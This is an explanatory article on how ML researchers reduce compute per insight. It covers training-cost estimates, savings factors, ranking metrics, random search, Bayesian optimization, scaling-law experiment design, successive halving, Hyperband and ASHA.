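# Experiment selection and search methods that reduce the compute needed per research insight

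## What a training experiment costs and how a saving is measured

To find out whether a new data filter, update rule or network design improves a model, a researcher usually has to train a model with it and measure the result. Training takes computing power, or compute. Experiment selection means choosing which training experiments to run, for how long and at what size, to learn as much as possible from limited compute. Its methods include statistical procedures that use earlier results to pick the next experiment, rules for abandoning weak runs, tests on small models, and search by LLM agents, which are large language models that propose experiments, run them and read the results in a loop.

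### The training run and its price

A language model is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. An update rule then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction error, called the loss, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Because a model can do well on text it has memorized, researchers set some text aside and measure the loss on that. Lower values of this validation loss are better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reserved about 660 million of the 23 billion tokens in its collection of web text for such tests.

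A learning curve plots validation loss against training progress, and typically drops fast and then flattens. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model from any point in training. A full run continues to its planned end at the scale that matters.

Training sets a model's parameters. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters), the number of layers, and the amount of text per update. One complete choice of hyperparameters, data and architecture is a configuration. Searching among configurations takes a lot of compute because testing a new hyperparameter value means training the whole model again, as Yang and Shami (2020) stress in *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*.

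Kaplan and colleagues also gave the cost estimate that most of the field still uses. When one token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters cost 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice that, another 4N. A run over D tokens therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

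operations. For a worked case, take Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, a study of how to mix sources of training text. Their main models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 32 billion tokens, which makes 6 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10¹⁰, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Suppose that a GPU, the chip that does the arithmetic, sustains 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One such run then takes about 232 GPU-hours. At $1.60 per GPU-hour, the November 2026 median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the run costs about $370.

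Costs vary widely around that figure. Willison (2025) describes nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small training program, which takes four hours and about $100 to produce a 561-million-parameter model that can just about hold a conversation. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the training of its 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The 6ND formula is rough and omits, among other things, the computation that grows with the length of text the model has in view. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted operations component by component for the Llama 2 models and found 12% more than 6ND for the smallest and 20% more for the largest. For models that send each token through only part of the network, *ÜberWeb* (2026) counts only the parameters active for a given token. Reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a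 task, takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass for the attempt and another through a reference model, for a total of about 10N operations per token instead of 6N. Chips also run below their rated speed, at 48% of it according to a nanochat model card on Hugging Face. Savings are usually measured by comparing two runs of the same kind on the same hardware, and much of this error cancels in such a comparison.

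### Why compute may run short before ideas do

For most of the field's history, researchers' time was scarce too, because somebody had to think of the experiment, write the code and fix the bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company now delegates a growing share of this work to its own models. According to Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

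Research has sped up less than code output. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that eight times the code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, if coding used to fill half the working day. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree, and that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful. Kwa then applies a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 2.8 times the labor gives 1.77 times the pace. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives a lower estimate, with engineering 1.6 times as fast and AI progress as a whole 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because compute for experiments is a separate input.

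The same formula gives a rough value for better experiment selection. Learning twice as much from each operation is much like doubling the compute, which multiplies the formula's result by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. The exponents are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that as labor becomes more plentiful, research depends more on how much researchers learn from each experiment. Experiments already account for a large share of what developers spend on compute and of what research agents spend.

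Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to consider an extreme version of this, with 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, and compute growing only at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and their estimates of the overall speed-up from 900 times the labor ranged from 2 to 20 times. One expected that running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while another expected a factor of 10. Five people from the interviewers' own network cannot settle the matter, but such different estimates are a good reason to look at measurements.

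The AI Accelerator Institute's account of Meta's research agent AIRA2 reports that most earlier agents ran on a single GPU, sat idle while each experiment finished and tested only 10 to 20 candidates a day.

### Sixty-four candidates

Suppose a researcher is considering four values for each of three hyperparameters. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 configurations. If each one takes a full run to test, testing them all would cost about $24,000 for the billion-parameter model above. For a model like Olmo 3, it would cost $176 million and take almost ten years on the same cluster.

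A researcher comparing 64 options can save compute in four ways. The first is to choose better candidates, for example by testing only 16 that look promising in light of earlier results, which takes the compute of 16 full runs. The second is to start all 64 and stop the weak ones early. Training each for an eighth of a run takes the compute of 8 full runs, and finishing the best eight takes another 7, for a total of 15. The third is to test at smaller scale, which can take much less compute than either. The researcher trains 64 proxy models, small models used only to predict which option will be best for a large one. If each takes a hundredth of the compute of a full run, the whole set takes 0.64 runs, and a full run of the winner brings the total to 1.64. The fourth is to reuse finished training. If the 64 options differ only in the last quarter of the run, the researcher can train once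 to the three-quarter mark, save a checkpoint and branch from it 64 times, which takes 0.75 + 16 = 16.75 runs.

The fractions here are only illustrative, and each saving risks missing the best configuration. It may be among the 48 that nobody tried, or it may have started slowly and been stopped early. The best configuration for small models may not be the best at full scale, which is called a rank reversal. This risk presumably grows as fidelity falls, meaning as the cheap experiment resembles the full run less closely in model size, data or training time. Starting from a checkpoint keeps the effects of the first three quarters of training, which may suit some of the 64 options better than others.

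### The savings factor

The savings factor is the compute a baseline needs to reach a result, divided by the compute the method needs to reach the same result. In the early-stopping example it is 64/15, or about 4.3, provided the cut keeps the best configuration.

Many papers instead report how much better the result is at equal compute. This number can look very different from the savings factor, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law (a fitted formula relating loss to model size, data or compute), the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, when the model size suits the budget, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%. A method that lowers the loss by 3.4% at equal compute therefore has a savings factor of 2.

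| Reduction in loss at equal compute | Equivalent savings factor |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 |
| 3.4% | 2 |
| 5% | 2.8 |
| 10.9% | 10 |

So a 5% lower loss and a 2.8-fold saving in compute can be the same finding, but the conversion depends on the shape of the loss curve. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula L = A/C^α + E, where E is loss that no amount of compute removes. If E is half the loss and the exponent α stays at 0.05, a 1% reduction in total loss is a 2% reduction in the removable part, and compute falls by a factor of 1.5 instead of the 1.2 it would be without E. A savings factor inferred from a better score is therefore weaker evidence than one measured by running both methods to the same target.

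The baseline matters just as much. Exhaustive testing is easy to beat, and the usual baseline is random search, which tries configurations drawn at random. With 64 candidates, random search takes 32.5 runs on average to find the best one, or 13 to find any of the best four. A method that reliably finds one of the best four in 8 runs has a savings factor of 8 over exhaustive testing, but only 1.6 over random search with the same target.

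A method can also look better than it is because the method it is compared with was badly tuned. Yang and Shami argue that a comparison of algorithms is fair only if all of them get the same level of tuning. When Baniecki and colleagues divided their text into 288 categories, the older way of drawing trial mixtures did not work at all with its default settings, so they tuned it before comparing it with their own. Even then, half of the proxy runs from their method predicted results better than the full set from the older one, a savings factor of more than 2 in proxy runs for equally good predictions.

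The compute used by the search belongs in the denominator. For the 288 categories, Baniecki and colleagues trained 1,024 proxy models of 60 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each. By the 6ND formula, that is 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 3.8 times the compute of the billion-parameter run whose data the search was meant to select. A researcher who wanted only that one model would need a very large improvement to justify the search. *ÜberWeb* puts the training of Llama 3.2 3B at 1.6 × 10²³ operations. The same search would add less than half a percent to a run of that size, assuming that its answer still holds for the bigger model.

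When an LLM agent runs the search, the cost also includes the tokens that the agent reads and writes. METR (2026) proposes comparing agents with people by what each achieves for the same total spending on tokens, experiment compute and human labor. Its test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in as little time as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor.

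### Getting the order right

An experiment that uses little compute can guide a choice between options as long as it ranks them correctly, even if it doesn't predict the exact loss of a full run. Two kinds of measure describe how well it ranks them.

Take five data sets, A to E, which full runs rank in that order, and two cheap tests that rank them slightly differently:

| Data set | Rank in full runs | Rank in cheap test 1 | Rank in cheap test 2 |
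|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the low-compute test and the full runs have the same winner. Five items form ten pairs. Test 1 gets two pairs wrong (A against B, and D against E), and so does Test 2 (B against C, and B against D), so both score 80%. Coin flips would score 50% on average.

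Rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that one version, Kendall's τ, is decision accuracy on another scale: τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.6 for both tests. Spearman's ρ penalizes large displacements more heavily. Its formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. The squared differences add up to 4 for test 1 and 6 for test 2, so ρ is 0.8 and 0.7 respectively.

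But the researcher would choose the wrong data set, B, using test 1 and the right one, A, using test 2, even though test 2 has the lower ρ. All these measures average over the whole list, while a researcher who will train only one large model cares mostly about the top of it. How serious the mistake is depends on how far B actually falls short of A, which ranks don't show.

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 data sets at several sizes. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the data set that ranked higher at 150 million parameters also ranked higher at 1 billion. By the 6ND formula, each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one.

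Some disagreements come from chance rather than scale. Two runs of the same configuration differ if they start from different random parameters or see the data in a different order. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points of benchmark accuracy between such repeats at their largest size. A single run of each cannot reliably rank two configurations that differ by less than that. Repeats help, but running each of the 64 candidates three times would raise the exhaustive search to 192 full runs. Heineman and colleagues instead averaged a model's scores over several late checkpoints of the same run, which made small models better predictors of large ones without any further training.

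## Choosing the next experiment: what theory promises

Random search needs the least theory. Suppose a researcher would be content with any configuration in the best 5%. A random draw misses that group with probability 0.95, and n independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For the best fraction q, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.05 and 59 draws, this comes to 95%. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) call this the rule of 59 in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. It holds for any number of hyperparameters and requires no assumptions about how the loss depends on them. At $370 per run of the billion-parameter model above, 59 full runs cost about $22,000. Hitting the best 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws. Successive halving, which stops most runs early, reduces the compute per draw but not the number of draws needed.

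The guarantee is about rank within the range the researcher draws from, and the best 5% of a poor range may still be poor. When a learning rate is drawn uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of draws land above 0.01, compared with a third when its logarithm is drawn uniformly over the same range. Splitting draws among several such sampling schemes doesn't remove the problem. Nishihara and colleagues prove that any rule for dividing draws among K schemes will, in some cases, repeatedly need about K times as many draws as using only the best scheme would.

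Each further draw also adds less. Navon and Bronstein (2022), in *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning*, derive how much less. Let F(x) be the probability that a random configuration reaches an accuracy of at most x. All of the first k draws fall at or below x with probability F(x)ᵏ, and the next one lands above it with probability 1 − F(x). The expected gain from draw k + 1 is therefore

∫ F(x)ᵏ (1 − F(x)) dx

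If accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral after k runs equals 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). That is 0.0076 after 10 runs, 0.0022 after 20 and 0.0003 after 59.

A researcher doesn't know F, so Navon and Bronstein replace it with the fraction of results so far that fall at or below x. The estimated gain then depends mostly on the top few results. The gap between the best and second-best accuracy has a weight of about 0.37/k, and the next gap down has about 0.27/k. A researcher can stop when the estimated gain is worth less than another run. But the theory behind this rule is weak at realistic budgets. Their bound on the error is 6√(ln k / k), which is 1.6 at k = 59, more than the range of possible accuracies.

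### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization, unlike random search, uses earlier results to pick the next configuration. It fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process. The model assumes that the losses of any set of configurations follow a joint normal distribution, and that the closer two configurations are, the more strongly their losses are correlated. With one common choice, the correlation at distance r is exp(−r²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ is roughly how far one can move a hyperparameter before the old result stops being informative. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and 0.14 at two.

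From the results so far, the model gives a predicted loss μ and a standard deviation σ for every untested configuration x. In the form that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, use, these are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y holds the measured losses, K the covariances among the tested configurations, k(x) the covariances between x and each of them, and s² the variance between repeat runs. Losses in these formulas are differences from the average the researcher expected beforehand.

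Suppose the researcher expected a loss of 3.05, with a standard deviation of 0.075, and the first run gives a noise-free result of 3.00. For a configuration one length scale away, the prediction moves 61% of the way towards that result, to 3.02, and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.06. For configurations far away, the prediction stays close to 3.05 and the standard deviation close to 0.075.

The next step is to turn predictions into a choice. Let f* be the lowest loss so far. A new run that ends at a loss f below f* improves on it by f* − f, and any other run improves on it by nothing. Averaging over the predicted normal distribution gives the expected improvement,

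EI = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f* − μ)/σ

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and φ is its density. The first term is large where the predicted loss is low, and the second is large where the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the best loss is 3.00 and there are two candidates. Candidate A sits among several earlier runs, so its prediction is precise. Candidate B is the configuration from the last example, one length scale from the nearest run.

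| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss μ | 2.99 | 3.02 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Expected improvement | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Expected improvement per unit of compute, if B costs twice as much | 0.011 | 0.008 |

B is the better choice because it has a fair chance of being much better than what the researcher already has, even though its most likely outcome is worse. But if B takes twice the compute, A gives more improvement per unit of compute.

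The researcher trains a few configurations spread over the range and fits the Gaussian process to the results, then repeatedly trains the configuration with the largest expected improvement and refits with the new result added. According to *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (Bull, 2011), the idea dates from 1974, but computers were then too slow to run it in full, and an efficient version appeared only in 1998.

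Bull also points out two weaknesses of expected improvement. It is short-sighted, because it ignores the value of information that would improve later choices, so it is the right criterion only if the next run is the last. It can also be overconfident. In practice the software estimates the model's overall scale of variation from the data, and Bull proves that with the usual estimate there are smooth functions whose minimum the method will probably never find. If the early results look flat, the estimated variation shrinks with every run until the model rules out a dip elsewhere. A different estimate of the scale fixes this, and making a small share of the choices at random further improves the worst-case guarantees.

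### Experiments that pin down a formula

A researcher may want to predict the loss of a run too large to test by fitting a scaling law, which describes how loss depends on model size or compute. The best experiments are then the ones that determine the law's parameters most precisely, even if their own loss is high. Statisticians call the problem of choosing such experiments optimal experimental design.

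Its central quantity is the Fisher information. Suppose the law is y = f(x; θ) plus noise with variance s², where θ stands for the unknown parameters. Let J(x) be the vector of derivatives of f with respect to each parameter, which measures how much the loss at x would change if the parameter changed a little. One run at x contributes the information matrix

J(x) J(x)ᵀ / s²

The contributions of separate runs add up, and the inverse of the sum approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted parameters. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of the sum, which minimizes the overall uncertainty in the parameters. A V-optimal design minimizes the variance of the predictions the researcher cares about.

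Take a law that is a straight line when the logarithm of the loss is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The researcher wants to predict a run that takes 10,000 units of compute and can afford only much smaller ones. If s is the noise of one run on the log scale, the standard error of the prediction is:

| Runs | Total compute | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at 1 unit, 2 at 10 units | 22 | 3.5s |
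| 2 at 1 unit, 2 at 100 units | 202 | 1.6s |
| 10 at 1 unit, 10 at 10 units | 110 | 1.6s |

Spreading the four runs more widely cuts the error by more than half but uses 202 units. Repeating the narrow design five times gives the same precision with 110 units, so many small runs are more efficient if the line is exactly straight. If the line bends somewhere above 10 units, the 20 small runs give a precise but wrong prediction, and the error can't be detected from their data.

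### Buying scaling-law runs one at a time

For most scaling laws, the derivatives in J depend on parameters the researcher doesn't know yet, so the design has to be updated as the fit changes. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this called SL². It starts from a list of possible runs with the compute each would take, a chosen form of scaling law, and a target region of large runs to predict.

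The researcher first trains the runs on the list that need the least compute, 2.5 runs for each parameter of the law. The program then fits the law from 64 different starting guesses. Very different parameter values often match the small runs equally well but give different predictions for the large ones, so the program groups fits with similar predictions in the target region and gives more weight to groups that match the data better. The remaining uncertainty about the target is the sum of the variance within each group and the difference between the groups' predictions. For each candidate run, the program calculates the expected reduction in this uncertainty and divides it by the run's compute raised to the power 0.4. The researcher trains the run with the highest score and repeats the cycle. Each decision took 1.3 seconds on the task with the most candidate runs.

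Li and colleagues tested SL² on recorded training runs from eight kinds of scaling study, with 65 laws in all. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the target runs, and cut off anything below −1. The low, middle and high budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the compute of the full list for six of the tasks. For the other two, where runs differ less in cost, they were 20%, 35% and 50%. Averaged over the eight tasks, the scores were:

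| Rule for choosing runs | Low budget | Middle budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Training everything on the list gave 0.71. At the high budget, SL² matched or beat that on every task, so compared with running the whole list, its savings factor was at least 10 on six tasks and at least 2 on two. Random choice is harder to beat. On the six tasks with the small budgets, SL² averaged 0.20 with 1% of the compute and random choice averaged 0.13 with 5%, a savings factor of more than 5 at that modest level of accuracy. Most of the gain comes from aiming at the target region, which the classical V-optimal rule already does. Tracking several rival fits adds little on average.

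A tenth of the data can produce a better fit than all of it. Li and colleagues explain that the laws are only approximately right, so many small runs can pull the fit away from the trend at large scale. Dropping small runs isn't enough, however, since fits to the half of each list that used more compute averaged 0.61.

Dividing expected improvement by compute raised to the power of 0.4 worked better than dividing by compute itself. At the middle budget, the average score was 0.68 with the 0.4 power and 0.55 with full division, which chose too many small runs. Ignoring compute altogether lowered the score to 0.36. For candidates A and B above, the 0.4 power would divide B's expected improvement by 1.32 instead of 2, and B would narrowly win again.

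These savings depend on starting with a good scaling law. For six of the tasks, Li and colleagues took the ten best forms from the public leaderboard of SLDBench, a test in which LLM agents look for scaling laws using all the data. They left out one study because its laws fitted badly even with all the data. They also warn that the method may fail where behaviour changes abruptly at a scale that the small runs don't reach.

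In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed that help. They gave eight LLM agents 30 sets of recorded experiments that a standard power law fits poorly, and asked each agent to find a formula that predicts larger runs. When the agents saw all the results at the start, their median R² was between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose and pay for each result, it fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and the share of attempts that did worse than guessing the average, or gave no usable prediction, rose from 11% to 32%. Attempts that bought every result did about as well as those that got the data free, so the loss came from the choice of experiments.

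The agents mostly chose runs that used little compute. One agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro chose eight runs in each of four groups of models but only two small ones in each of 14 others, and assumed that the same exponent held for every group. Its R² was −10.8, and the 14 thinly sampled groups accounted for 96% of the squared error. Meng and colleagues also fitted one fixed law to data that simple rules had selected. With 2% of the full compute budget, choosing the runs that used the least compute in every group gave a median R² of −1.46, while sampling each group from its least to its most compute-intensive runs gave about 0. So the bend that was only a possibility in the straight-line example seems to be the normal case, at least in data chosen for being hard to fit. Agents can still get good results with little compute. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best median R², 0.57, while using a median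 of 4% of the full budget.

### Many hyperparameters

Bull gives the worst-case limit for methods that search for the best configuration. With d hyperparameters and n noise-free runs, no strategy can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than

n^(−ν/d)

where ν measures how smooth the loss is. The proof divides the space into 2n cells and hides a dip in one of them. After n runs at least half the cells are still unvisited, and the dip may be in any of those. Smoothness helps because a narrow dip in a smooth function has to be shallow.

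With ν = 1, halving the guaranteed error takes 4 times as many runs for two hyperparameters, 32 times for five and 1,024 times for ten. With ν = 2, it takes 32 times as many for ten. An evenly spaced set of configurations, fixed before any results come in, reaches the same rate, so learning from earlier results doesn't improve the worst-case rate. Bull therefore doubts that worst-case rates are a good measure of search methods, since in practice any good adaptive method beats a fixed grid.

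For a long time, practical results seemed to match the pessimistic theory. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, report a widespread belief that Gaussian processes stop being useful beyond about 20 dimensions. They attribute much of the problem to length scales. If every hyperparameter runs from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random configurations grows with the square root of the number of hyperparameters, d, and is about 4 when d is 100. With a length scale of 0.5, that distance is eight length scales, and the correlation is practically zero. The model then makes nearly the same prediction for every untested configuration. Expected improvement is flat almost everywhere, and the numerical search for its maximum stays where it started, so Bayesian optimization becomes random search with extra computation.

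A simple remedy is to make the model expect a longer length scale as the number of dimensions grows, which means assuming that the loss changes only gradually with each hyperparameter. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) made this one change in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, and standard Bayesian optimization then beat more elaborate methods on several realistic problems.

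Why it works is less clear. Papenmeier and colleagues find that on problems with around 1,000 dimensions, success comes from searching near the best configurations so far, not from modeling the whole space accurately. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) found that neither of two common techniques for keeping the search local improved the method of Hvarfner and colleagues on six problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. They also found no convincing evidence that more complex models do better than a well-built Gaussian process. They allowed 1,000 evaluations per problem, which is reasonable for a simulated walking robot but would cost $370,000 in full runs of the billion-parameter model.

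### No free lunch

Doumont and colleagues also ran the methods on three artificial test functions, and a different method performed best on each by a wide margin. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a more general result, the no-free-lunch theorem. All search methods that never test the same configuration twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning losses to a finite set of configurations.

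A small case shows why. Suppose three configurations are each either good or bad, and all eight possible assignments are equally likely. If the first configuration is good, four assignments remain. The second is good in two of them and bad in the other two, and the same is true of the third. The first result therefore carries no information about the other two configurations, so no method can use it to choose between them.

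The theorem applies only to the average over all assignments, so it doesn't prove, as people sometimes claim, that no search method can beat random search in general. Nearly all of those assignments have no pattern, so a learning rate of 0.0010 might give an excellent model and 0.0011 a useless one. Real training losses mostly vary smoothly with the learning rate, and a method that assumes this can do consistently better than random search on them. The theorem does imply that every saving over random search depends on some assumption about the problem and disappears where that assumption fails. Nishihara and colleagues also point out that confirming a method beats random search on a new problem requires running random search too, which uses up part of the saving.

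### Noise

Say that the losses of repeat runs have a standard deviation of 0.01 and that one option is truly better than another by 0.005. If the researcher trains each option n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01 × √(2/n). The usual test at the 95% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Since the observed gap is larger than the true one about half the time, even odds of detecting it require

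0.005 = 1.96 × 0.01 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.01 / 0.005)² ≈ 31

A 50% chance of settling one comparison therefore takes 62 runs in total, or about $23,000 for the billion-parameter model. An 80% chance takes 63 runs per option, and a gap half as large takes four times as many.

Choosing the better option is easier than proving that it is better. A researcher who trains each option once and keeps the one with the lower loss is right 64% of the time. This rises to 76% with four runs of each option and 88% with 11.

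Noise does more harm when there are many candidates. If 64 configurations are equally good and each gets one run, the lowest measured loss will on average be about 0.023 below the true loss, more than four times the gap in the example. Using that lucky result as f* in the formula for expected improvement makes every other configuration look less promising than it is. A common remedy is to take f* from the model's predictions at the tested configurations instead of the raw results. The Gaussian process helps because its noise term lets nearby configurations serve as partial repeats of one another.

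Noise also weakens the guarantees. For a loss with ν = 1 and ten hyperparameters, Wang and colleagues prove a rate of about n^(−1/10) without noise and n^(−1/12) with it, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound therefore takes about 4,096 times as many runs with noise, compared with 1,024 times as many without it.

Whether a gap of 0.005 justifies 62 runs depends on how much compute it would save. On a loss of 3.00, it is a 0.17% reduction, equivalent to a compute saving of about 3.4% under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. The comparison would save more compute than it used only if the final run took more than 1,800 times the compute of each test run and the gap persisted at that size.

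## Stopping weak runs early: successive halving and its guarantees

Random search and Bayesian optimization, as described above, train every configuration to the end, including those that look hopeless after a few percent of the run. Successive halving stops such runs early. The researcher trains all the candidates briefly, ranks them by validation loss, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. The original version drops half the candidates at each cut, hence the name. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) recommends keeping only a third or a quarter, and reports that the results are not very sensitive to the choice.

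Take the 64 configurations again and keep a quarter at each cut. All 64 train for 1/64 of a full run, the best 16 continue to 1/16, the best 4 to 1/4, and the best one to the end. If the survivors start from scratch at each stage, every stage takes the compute of one full run (64 × 1/64, 16 × 1/16 and so on), for a total of 4. If they resume from checkpoints, the later stages take only the additional training:

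64 × 1/64 + 16 × (1/16 − 1/64) + 4 × (1/4 − 1/16) + 1 × (1 − 1/4) = 3.25

For the billion-parameter model, that is about $1,200 instead of $24,000. Exhaustive testing takes about 20 times as much compute (64/3.25), and random search, which averages 32.5 runs, takes 10 times as much. Both figures assume that the best configuration survives. It has to rank in the top 16 after only 500 million of its 32 billion tokens, in the top 4 after 2 billion, and first after 8 billion.

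Extra candidates add little compute. A search that starts with 256 candidates and makes its first cut at 1/256 of a full run uses as much compute as 4 full runs, and one that starts with 1,024 uses as much as 4.75. But with 1,024 candidates, the first cut comes after only 31 million tokens, when the losses may be poor predictors of the final ranking.

### When the best candidate is sure to survive

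*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) works out how much compute is enough to guarantee that a search finds the best configuration. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of many slot machines with a limited number of pulls. Each configuration is a machine, and each pull is a fixed amount of further training. Unlike a slot machine's average payoff, which settles at a rate that statistics can predict, a learning curve may settle at any rate, and may rise and fall on the way.

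Number the configurations from best to worst, and let νᵢ be the final loss of configuration i. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any configuration's loss is from its own final value at time t or later. Two configurations are certain to be in the right order once both losses are within half the gap between their final values. If γ⁻¹(a) is the time by which every curve is within a of its final loss, successive halving with half the candidates kept at each cut returns the best of n whenever its total budget exceeds

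2⌈log₂ n⌉ × (n + Σ γ⁻¹((νᵢ − ν₁)/2))

The sum runs from i = 2 to n, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The required budget grows when curves settle slowly and when final losses are close together. If the distance to the final loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, separating two configurations whose final losses differ by 0.01 takes ten times as long as separating two that differ by 0.1. Clearly bad configurations add little to the sum. If all candidates train for equally long, they may all have to continue until the best can be distinguished from the second best.

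For n candidates with evenly spaced final losses and curves that settle roughly as 1/t, Jamieson and Talwalkar compare a budget of about 4n log₂ n for successive halving with n² for training every candidate equally. The equal-training budget is only 2.7 times as large with 64 candidates, and 26 times as large with 1,024. The 20-fold saving in the example is therefore much larger than the theorem guarantees for 64 candidates.

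The theorem assumes that every curve settles at some final loss and that the losses don't depend on which runs the researcher continues. It also assumes a large enough budget, which a researcher can't check without knowing γ or the gaps. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without a known rate of settling, nobody can confirm that a configuration is the best or rule one out, because any configuration's loss might still drop later. For budgets that are too small, they prove a limit on how far the chosen configuration can fall short of the best. But this limit is weak, since with 64 candidates and curves that settle as 1/t, it is 36 times the limit for equal training.

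### Hyperband

In a talk with the same title as their paper, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) describe the timing of the first cut as the catch in successive halving. An early cut may drop the best configuration before it pulls ahead, and a late one wastes compute on bad runs. Hyperband avoids the choice by running several schedules, called brackets, with the first cut at different times. Each bracket draws new random configurations and takes roughly the same compute. For runs with a shortest length of 1/64, the formula in the Hyperband paper gives four brackets:

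| First cut | Configurations and how far they train | Compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|
| At 1/64 | 64 to 1/64, 16 to 1/16, 4 to 1/4, 1 to the end | 3.25 |
| At 1/16 | 22 to 1/16, 5 to 1/4, 1 to the end | 3.06 |
| At 1/4 | 8 to 1/4, 2 to the end | 3.5 |
| None | 4 to the end | 4 |

Together, the brackets test 98 configurations with the compute of 13.8 full runs. The last bracket is plain random search, so Hyperband is at most about 3.5 times slower than random search, even if short runs are useless as a guide. This protection is very inefficient if short runs are a good guide, because repeating the first bracket four times would test 256 configurations with the compute of 13 full runs. In all but two of their experiments, Li and colleagues found that the bracket with the earliest cuts outperformed Hyperband when run alone. They concluded that early cuts are generally safe for neural networks.

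Li and colleagues also describe the trouble caused by hyperparameters whose best value depends on the amount of training. For example, decision trees should be allowed to grow deeper when there is more data, so a test on a small sample favors trees that are too shallow for the full dataset. They advise replacing such a setting with an equivalent that doesn't depend on the amount of training, such as a minimum number of examples per leaf.

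### ASHA: many machines

Successive halving leaves most of a large cluster idle. If each stage keeps a quarter of the runs, a search that starts on 64 machines uses 16 in the second stage, then 4, then one. The search lasts as long as a full run but uses only 5% of the available machine time. Each stage must also wait for the slowest run in the previous one, and run times can vary widely. In one test in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, by Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), full runs took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes.

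That paper introduced ASHA, the asynchronous successive halving algorithm, which doesn't wait for stages to finish. When a machine becomes free, the program checks each stage, starting with the longest runs, for a configuration that is in the best quarter of that stage's results so far and hasn't moved up. If there is one, the machine trains it to the next length. Otherwise, the machine starts training a new random configuration.

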